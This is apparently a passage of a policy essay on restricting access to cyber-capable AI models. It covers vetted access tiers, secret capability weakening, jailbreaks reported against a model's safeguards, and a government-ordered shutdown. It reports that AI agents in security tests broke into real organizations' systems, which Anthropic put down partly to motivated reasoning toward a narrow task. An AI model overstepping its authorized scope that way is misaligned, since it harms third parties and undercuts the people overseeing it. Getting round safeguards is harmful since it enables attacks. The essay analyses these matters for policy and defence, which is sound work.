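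A developer can also offer a model through a product limited to specific tasks, instead of filtering requests in open-ended conversation. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning service, uses the Mythos model to search a customer's code and suggest patches for a person to review. Pogorelec reports that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 this way without joining the program for vetted security professionals. The service lets them use the model to find flaws without giving them open-ended access to it, although a small clinic is unlikely to have an Enterprise plan.

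#### Silent weakening

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one restriction that users could not see, on advanced AI development such as building systems to train large models or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's system card on how it worked. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, for instance by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, rather than send the requests to another model. The company's reason was that recent models could speed up AI development. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

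Researchers were furious within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that Anthropic would underhandedly take away access to a research tool. Others objected to who benefited from the limits. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it lent weight to the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research.

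Anthropic apologized the day after the launch, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and agreed to make the limits visible. These requests now go openly to Opus 4.8, the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about self-interest, because the limits remained.

LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company's argument for secrecy, which was that invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly. This is probably because a visible block helps people find the boundary and work around it, so the developer needs a wider margin. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

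Secret limits harm security work more than that gain justifies. Even limits that affect 0.03% of requests give everyone in the field a reason to doubt the answers they receive. A technician who meets an open block can try another model or call a colleague, but one who unknowingly receives weakened instructions for removing malware may put an infected server back into service. Outside evaluators also can't count wrongful blocks if they can't distinguish them from ordinary bad answers.

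#### Leaving attack material out of training

The remaining method is to make the model itself less skilled at hacking. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

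Anthropic's experience with Opus 5 helps explain why the effect was so small. The company avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but the model became much better at them as its general ability improved. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. Mythos 5 was better at exploiting flaws, however. It achieved the most serious level of attack 13 times, compared with four times for Opus 5. On the Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits in 88% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52%.

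Some of that difference may be because Mythos 5 is a stronger model overall. Still, the pattern is encouraging for defenders. Finding flaws seems to depend largely on understanding code, which any good programming model learns, while exploiting them may depend more on specialized practice. If so, leaving out attack training would reduce a model's offensive skill more than its defensive skill.

This method matters most for open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people who download a model can run it without the developer's classifiers. They can also train it further on attack material, though that takes effort and expertise. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the method is clumsy because it removes the skill for everyone, including a verified red team, and the developer would have to train another version to restore it.

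### Whether to start strict or start open

Anthropic started with strict safeguards and then loosened them. It accepted overly broad safeguards on Fable 5 so that it could release the model sooner. The realistic alternative to the strict filter may therefore have been a later release rather than a looser filter. The choice benefited people who never ask about security but disadvantaged security teams.

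Others complained too. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" at launch. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that some of his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

A developer that starts loosening its restrictions in response to complaints like these will tend to go too far. Blocked programmers complain within minutes, but attackers don't report their successes, and investigators may take months to connect an attack to a model, if they ever do. The developer needs to look for misuse as actively as users report false positives, and to repeat its jailbreak tests after each change.

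A developer that starts with few restrictions can learn which requests attackers actually make and then block only those. But it would learn this after attackers had already harmed people. Adding restrictions then would not undo the harm, and it would disrupt the work of defenders who had come to depend on the model. Starting with few restrictions makes sense when a single failure does limited damage, or when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

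The choice can therefore differ by activity. Searching source code for flaws is a good candidate to allow at first, because defenders do it constantly and other models do it nearly as well. Writing exploits for newly found flaws is a better candidate to block at first, at least while the model is ahead of anything attackers can download. That lead has recently lasted four to seven months. A developer could commit in advance to reviewing each block when an open-weight model catches up, so that no block stays in place merely because nobody complained loudly enough. Fable 5's original rule on flaw-finding worked similarly, since a flaw was supposed to leave the blocked category once other widely available models could find it.

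## Admitting vetted users to tiers with fewer restrictions

A filter based only on the content of a request has to treat a bank's red team and a ransomware gang the same way if they send the same request. If the developer also checks who is asking, it can keep strict limits for the public and relax them for people with a legitimate need. How much this helps depends on how reliably the check separates defenders from attackers and how many defenders can pass it.

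### Differential access

In 2025, researchers who set out differential access as a strategy objected that developers deciding who could use a capability considered how people might misuse it, but rarely asked which important defenders could use it safely. The researchers described three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous.

"Promote access" suits low-risk capabilities, which the developer spreads as widely as it can, for instance by publishing the model or paying for defenders to use it. The same approach can suit a stronger capability once open-weight models match it. "Manage access" suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who its customers are and gives different groups different levels of help. "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a criminal gang the skills of a government's hackers.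 Only a few selected defenders get these, perhaps through a service the developer supervises.

To choose an approach, the developer first rates the model's hacking skill on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-funded government's hackers), using its highest score in any area. It then sets a goal, such as reducing the number of flaws in open-source software, which narrows the list of defenders to consider. Finally, it ranks those defenders by maturity (how securely and readily they could use the capability) and criticality (how much depends on them).

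| Group | Maturity | Criticality | Example | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Makers of operating systems | First |
| Low-maturity critical actors | Low | High | Many energy and water utilities | First, with extra support |
| Force multipliers | High | Lower | Independent security researchers | Second |

The researchers want everyone who receives an advanced capability to meet a basic security standard, but some of the utilities they rank in the first group would probably fail it. They suggest favoring software suppliers and security companies whose work protects such organizations. Rules on whether security companies may use a model for their clients can therefore matter as much to a small utility as rules on who may join.

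### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's program used to have a single level, which covered its Opus and Sonnet models. *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants, describes the three tiers that replaced it on October 6, 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorized penetration testing, exploit writing, building attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
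| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes recent Mythos models, so the tiers differ in their safeguards. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access, and running such a system does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access. A power company that wants to rehearse an attack on its own grid must go through the slowest review, which Anthropic conducts with the US government.

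#### What applicants must show

To get Defense Access, an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must supply its registration details and attest that its staff log in with more than a password. It must also replace its API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require a login method that a fake website cannot capture and will ban long-lived keys.

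Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on which outside systems the team's computers can reach. Applicants also need a track record, which an in-house team can show with a recognized security certificate or a paid bug bounty program (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also provide its testers' qualifications, published work or a redacted test report, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

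A testing firm can qualify with one industry credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. For Specialized Access, an organization must also show its authority to test critical systems and list the tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access.

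#### What remains restricted

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose, though an attacker can leave the purpose out. The published list is not exhaustive. Evading antivirus software isn't on it, but Anthropic prohibited that on Fable 5, so a red team that needs to rehearse it should ask Anthropic before relying on the program.

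Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Retention matters to incident responders because their evidence may contain stolen passwords, as Hugging Face's did. Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally without retention. Anthropic is also developing a way for eligible organizations to store the data in cloud systems they control, but it is not yet generally available.

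Anthropic warns approved members that its classifiers may still block permitted work. The program changes only Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, so someone with Specialized Access faces the same biology restrictions as before.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's pilot program from February, Trusted Access for Cyber, has become Daybreak Trusted Access, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments done with the system owner's permission, and controlled research on security flaws. Both tiers reduce refusals, but only on some models.

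| Models | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organization also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
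| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue therefore makes no difference on OpenAI's newest general models. A security analyst with Blue gets the same answers from GPT-6.2 Astra as someone with no approval, and has to use an older model for requests that the safeguards block.

Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. OpenAI reserves Red for businesses and other organizations, with exceptions for a few individuals. A large contract doesn't guarantee access to either tier. Approved access doesn't work until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects, and some products require the user to switch it on as well. These settings keep most of a company's staff on standard safeguards, but a newly approved member who doesn't know about them may think the program has failed.

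### How the programs treat small applicants and client work

Anthropic offers independent researchers more access than OpenAI does. A researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work and expect an answer in about two days. OpenAI would offer the same person reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company has a standard way for individuals to get access to its least restricted tier. This is awkward for bug bounty hunters, who often work alone and may need to demonstrate an attack to get paid.

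Small testing firms can also tell more easily whether they qualify with Anthropic, because it publishes the evidence it accepts. However, they must apply through the API or an Enterprise plan, since the cheaper Team plan includes only Defense Access. OpenAI lists subjects it may ask about, including the applicant's security capabilities and intended work, but doesn't say what evidence would normally be enough. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen security more broadly, which a large vendor can do more easily than a two-person consultancy.

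The rules on client work are harder to compare. Anthropic first approves members to use Claude on their own systems, then requires a separate application for each service they sell. Once approved, a security company may have its staff use Claude for a customer, as long as the customer receives only results the staff have reviewed. It may also apply to build Claude into a defensive product, but Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt or otherwise direct the model.

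OpenAI lets members test a system they don't own if they have explicit permission, so a consultant can apparently use Daybreak on a client's network. But members may not resell Daybreak, build it into a product or give clients access. Companies that want to serve customers must use a separate partner program. These rules determine whether a hospital that relies on an outside security firm benefits from the models at all.

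### The dispute over breadth

#### The positions in April 2026

A week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI expanded its own program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of the process over time.

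OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published later that month, rejected limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". OpenAI argued that criminals could already get useful help from less advanced models and that stronger ones would almost certainly spread around the world, but that developers could influence how well defenders had prepared by then. It did not want unrestricted release either, and proposed stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models.

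Anthropic had first admitted more than 50 organizations. It expected them to work on software that makes up a very large portion of what attackers can target, so a small group could protect many people. Before any wider release, it planned to refine new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

The companies' practices differed less than their arguments. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.4, only to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. In May it introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, initially for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a publicly known software flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of an attack, the version for verified defenders wrote one, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would try it on a live system.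 OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled.

Both companies thus limited their least restricted model to a small group of users. OpenAI gave verified defenders outside that group access to GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not offer to such defenders.

#### Evidence on each side

Glasswing's results give one reason to start small. Open-source maintainers could not keep up with the flaws that Anthropic and its partners found, so having thousands more people search the same projects would mostly have added to the backlog. Companies that search their own code repair flaws much faster. Wider access would help most among organizations that can repair what they find, and there are far more than 50 of those.

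Limiting access to a small group also gives the developer commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with early access may build products that its competitors cannot match. Anthropic and OpenAI both profit from selling restricted models, so each has a financial interest in whom it admits. Published criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it, since Anthropic says that supplying the evidence it lists does not guarantee approval.

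#### How the companies moved

Anthropic had widened access to more than 200 companies and governments by June, according to Axios. That month, Anthropic wrote that it also planned to offer Mythos-level capabilities to many more organizations for specific defensive tasks.

In August, Anthropic began to separate access to the model's results from access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that users who can steer a model directly pose the greatest danger. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Anthropic therefore started working with security companies to put Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. This resembles OpenAI's April plan to reach small hospitals and water utilities through security vendors and government-supported programs.

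The October tiers completed the change by admitting individuals. Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access, so the original small group is becoming the top tier of a larger program.

OpenAI, by contrast, narrowed individuals' access with its newest models. In April it had described automated checks meant to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. By December, individuals who passed those checks had no special access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber required approval beyond Daybreak Red. The change is consistent with OpenAI's rule that stronger models need stronger vetting, but OpenAI now has the narrower program for individuals despite having argued for broad access. Access also depends on where defenders live. In June, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was adding partners in Europe and Asia while US export controls kept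 foreign nationals off Anthropic's models.

### Comparing a tier with a looser filter

A developer that wants to block fewer defenders can loosen its filter for everyone or exempt vetted users. In the earlier hypothetical model, where 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, loosening the strict filter for everyone spared 39,960 legitimate requests and let through 40 more malicious ones.

Suppose instead that the strict filter stays in place for the public, while vetted users, who send 80% of the 999,000 legitimate requests, are exempt. The filter would have blocked 5% of their requests, so the exemption spares:

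80% × 999,000 × 5% = 39,960

Defenders as a whole get the same relief. The cost depends on *m*, the share of malicious requests that come from inside the tier, whether from dishonest members or from thieves using their accounts. The strict filter would have stopped 99% of these, so the number of additional malicious requests that get through is:

99% × 1,000 × *m* = 990*m*

The exemption would let through fewer additional malicious requests than the looser filter, which would let through 40, as long as *m*, the share of malicious requests that come from inside the tier, is below about 4%. If *m* were 1%, the exemption would let through about 10 more. If it were 10%, the exemption would let through 99 more, and loosening the filter would be safer.

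The 4% limit is demanding because it requires malicious requests to be about 20 times rarer among vetted users' requests than in the traffic as a whole. At that limit, vetted users send 80% of the legitimate requests and only 4% of the malicious ones. A smaller tier has to meet the same standard. If vetted users sent 40% of the legitimate requests, the exemption would spare 19,980 legitimate requests, and it would allow fewer malicious requests per legitimate request spared than the looser filter only if *m* were below about 2%.

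The comparison assumes that:

- the filter makes mistakes at the same rate for vetted and unvetted users
- the exemption removes the filter completely
- a malicious request does equal harm wherever it comes from
- the existence of the tier does not change what attackers do

None of these assumptions is quite true. Security professionals probably trigger the filter more often than others do, so exempting them would bring more relief than the calculation suggests. Real tiers keep some restrictions, which lowers both the relief and the risk. But the risk could also be higher than calculated, because a tier may offer a more permissive model and attackers have a reason to seek accounts that can use it. If each malicious request inside the tier did five times as much harm, the limit on *m* would fall from 4% to about 0.8%, or eight requests in the example, which an intruder with one stolen account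 could send in a few minutes.

Both policies block 9,990 legitimate requests, but they affect different users. The looser filter blocks 1% of legitimate requests across all users, while the tier blocks none from vetted users and still blocks 5% from unvetted users.

### Leaks, stolen accounts and insiders

#### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, describes them as a small group in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup, to help locate the model. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's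 credentials and could also access other unreleased models.

The users reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and The Decoder found no sign that their access extended beyond the contractor's systems. But they still had access when Bloomberg reported on them, roughly two weeks after the announcement. Monitoring designed to catch hacking requests would have been unlikely to flag someone building a website, so detecting this kind of intruder requires checks on who is connecting and from where.

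The breach is weak evidence against vetting customers, because the security failure was at a supplier. It does show that approving only a few organizations can still give many people access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the fact that hobbyists got in with a contractor's login doesn't establish that.

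To illustrate Lindner's point about numbers, suppose that each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of leaking it or losing an account to a thief. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 5% with 50 people and about 95% with 3,000. A developer that admits thousands of defenders should therefore expect some leaks, and plan to detect them quickly and limit what an intruder can do. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users per organization serve this purpose, as does its rule that an organization with too many users loses access until it is back within the limit.

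#### Stolen accounts

Criminals already trade in access to AI services. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage that someone else had run up, and an organization whose bill came to nearly $1 million. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security. These accounts were not in a vetted tier, but an account with fewer safeguards would presumably be worth more to an attacker, because providers don't offer that access to everyone who pays.

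The companies' login rules address this threat. A key that expires within seven days is worth much less to someone who plans to resell it. In June, OpenAI began requiring phishing-resistant login for individuals who use its most permissive models. It also accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has listed in advance. These measures reduce *m*, but not to zero, because a thief could still take over an employee's computer inside the approved network.

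#### Insiders

A dishonest employee has a real name, a valid account and a plausible reason to ask for an exploit. Background checks exclude some people with criminal records, but they do little about someone who later becomes dishonest or is pressured into acting for a foreign government. Retained data helps more because it gives investigators a record tied to a known person. It may also deter people who would misuse an anonymous account.

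Vetting also leaves a gap because the developer verifies the user but largely takes the target on trust. A red team confirms that it gets permission for each test, but the model usually can't tell whether the server it is attacking belongs to the client. OpenAI acknowledged in May that broader access would require greater confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission. The developer could require members to register the addresses they are allowed to test, and then block attacks on any others. This would suit a bank that tests its own servers better than a researcher who studies software on many machines.

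### Defenders who cannot qualify or cannot benefit

Defense Access is fairly cheap and quick to obtain, so the entry requirements explain only part of why poorer defenders miss out. Anthropic excludes free accounts, and its December login rules will take some work to meet. A larger obstacle is a lack of staff to use the access. For example, a school district whose only technician also handles routine IT support gains little from permission to analyze malware with Mythos.

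Usage credits have the same limitation. Anthropic's August announcement included $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that "credits are not maintainers" and that they help projects that already have people to do the work. Some of the credits will go toward automating repairs, which could help maintainers with little time, but people still need to review the patches.

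Red Team Access is much harder for poor organizations to get. A city water company is unlikely to employ certified testers, so it would have to hire an outside firm, and Anthropic tells such organizations to have the firm apply. This arrangement is a reasonable use of scarce expertise, since one good firm can test many utilities, but it fails if no approved firm works in the region or the utility can't afford the fee. A developer could check for this problem by recording which kinds of organizations benefit from the tier, including the clients of approved firms, and comparing them with the organizations that attackers hit most often.

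### Accidents by authorized users' AI agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real systems during authorized security tests. The testers had legitimate purposes, and vetting would not have excluded them.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The models were attempting standard practice exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company.

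The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected. Anthropic notes that the models ran without the safeguards that ship with released versions, as is usual in such tests. Paganini (2026) writes in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* that the company had documented a fourth incident with the same cause by September.

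The UK's AISI had a separate incident between July 25 and 28. Its testers had given agents internet access on purpose and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's count of 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two exercises. The attempts were unsuccessful, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one case, a developer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted to a real software project.

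These counts do not measure the chance that an ordinary user's agent will attack a stranger. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs could understate the risk, since most of those runs may have had no route to the internet and so no way to reach anyone. AISI's 19 instances in 122 attempts may overstate it because all of them arose in two exercises with unusually permissive conditions. A useful estimate would count only agents that have both fewer safeguards and a connection to outside systems, as some vetted users' agents will.

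AISI said its test conditions did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, but iTnews notes that Glasswing partners also received the model without the classifiers built into Fable 5. A partner with a badly configured test network could have had a similar accident.

#### Errors by testers and by models

The testers were partly to blame. In AISI's case, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Anthropic and its testing partner had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated.

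Better instructions would help but would not be enough. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes Anthropic's diagnosis, which included "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task, as well as the failure of operational security. A careful human tester who found signs of a real company's system would normally stop and ask, but vetting only the human user does not show whether the model will do the same.

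Because of these incidents, safeguards within a tier also need to guard against an agent's mistakes. A classifier that blocks exploit writing gets in a red team's way, but it might also stop the team's agent from attacking the wrong target. If the developer removes the classifier, another control has to limit what the agent can reach. Anthropic requires outbound network controls for Red Team and Specialized Access, and these could contain an agent even if it misjudged where it was. Anthropic does not list them as a requirement for Defense Access, whose members may also run Mythos as an agent, though with more safeguards.

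AISI noticed the problem on July 28, when its security team saw unusual data leaving its systems. It stopped the tests, isolated the affected environments and cut off access to the models the same day. AISI has scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

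Small security firms rarely have a team watching their networks for unusual transfers at all hours. The safest arrangement for them may be a test environment supplied by the developer, where the agent can reach only systems on an approved list and a person has to confirm any addition. This would slow some legitimate tests, but much less than a refusal would.

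## When governments overrule a developer's restrictions

The US government objected to Anthropic's restrictions twice in 2026, first as too strict and then as too weak. In February, the Defense Department tried to make the company drop two limits on military use of Claude. In June, the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw Fable 5 after officials concluded that people could get past the model's safeguards.

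### The shutdown of Fable 5

#### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a week before Fable 5 came out. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners and work with the government to choose those partners. It states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

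Trump's order also directed the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Even so, Anthropic let the US government and the UK's AISI test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

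#### Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers then bypassed those safeguards. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the findings to the Treasury secretary, the Commerce secretary and the national cyber director. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Amazon is therefore unlikely to have reported the findings merely to hurt Anthropic, but that doesn't show its concern was justified.

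Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read the report at Anthropic's request. In her account, quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the researchers had used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She concluded that their requests were defensive, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability to carry them out without making its models worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

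Anthropic's finding that weaker models could produce the same results supported her view that the report was unremarkable. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the security leaders who protested the shutdown described as open-source. The results Amazon reported therefore gave attackers nothing new by the counterfactual test. But a bypass can unlock more than its discoverers tried, and officials had to consider that too.

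#### The order of June 12 and the reasons for it

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Its ban on foreign nationals, which led to the worldwide shutdown, also covered the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

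*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays a fuller version of the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had indeed resisted requests to pull Fable 5.

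Journalists reported other motives. Axios mentioned concerns about Chinese access to Mythos, and Homeland Security Newswire cited unauthorized access to restricted models as well as the bypassed safeguards.

These concerns call for different remedies. Concern about Chinese access might justify limits on foreign users, although a spy could borrow an American's account. A faulty safeguard doesn't justify such limits, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still left the supposed cyber weapon available to every American customer.

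Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Both points made it harder to dismiss the suspicion that the administration was punishing a company it disliked, though neither proves it.

An emergency order can still be reasonable before the facts are clear. Suppose that a shutdown costs a model's users an amount *C* per day, and that a serious jailbreak would do harm *H* per day beyond what attackers could do with other models. If *p* is the chance that the jailbreak is serious, another day of shutdown is worthwhile when:

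*p* > *C* ÷ *H*

If the harm prevented would be 50 times the harm a shutdown would do, a 2% chance of it (*p* = 0.02) is enough to justify the shutdown. But officials should revise *p* as evidence comes in. On the first day, Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had reported, and government testers could have checked that claim quickly. The argument from uncertainty therefore supports a shutdown of a few days much better than one of 18 days.

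#### The security leaders' letter

Stamos and the other signers sent their letter to the Commerce secretary and the national cyber director on Sunday, June 14. SC Media counted at least 26 current and former chief security officers among the first 126 names. The letter asked the government to lift the order. The signers disagreed on whether governments should regulate AI at all, but they agreed that future rules should rest on scientific evidence and a democratic rule-making process, with restrictions used only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety. They also asked for transparent enforcement and, as Defense One reports, enough time for companies to fix a problem.

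Some security professionals found the letter unconvincing. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, criticized signers who had presented Mythos as a threat and now played down its abilities. Zack Korman of the startup Embroidery pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos. His objection weakens the claim that the order took the best models away from defenders. Most of them lost Fable 5, which already blocked much of their work, while the few with Mythos 5 lost much more.

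#### Restoration and the cost of the fix

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

In the meantime, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also causes more false positives in routine coding. The technique had yielded only routine defensive work that other models would do, so blocking it denied attackers almost nothing and inconvenienced programmers. The classifier may also stop more dangerous variants, but the 99% figure covers only the reported technique.

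Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### Licensing in practice

On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration and quotes OpenAI's objection that this should not become "the long-term default".

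That day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June 2 order had in effect established compulsory preapproval. Groups that rarely agree reached the same conclusion. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and noted that nobody had reported an expert-led evaluation behind the Fable 5 order. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary in name only.

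A developer may decline the government's review, but it has now seen officials shut down a competitor's product within days of release. Few companies would risk that with a model that was so expensive to train. The order nonetheless disclaims licensing because, according to an analysis in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and the order did not invoke one.

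Under an open licensing system, applicants would at least know what to prove, how long a decision takes and where to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of licensing because it came after the release and followed no agreed threshold. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

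On August 3, five senators wrote to the administration asking for its standards for restricting a model, its legal authority to do so, and the procedure by which a company could present evidence or appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fixable weakness, and an ability too dangerous to release. Anthropic's draft severity scale is meant to answer part of that question, but the government would have to adopt it or something similar.

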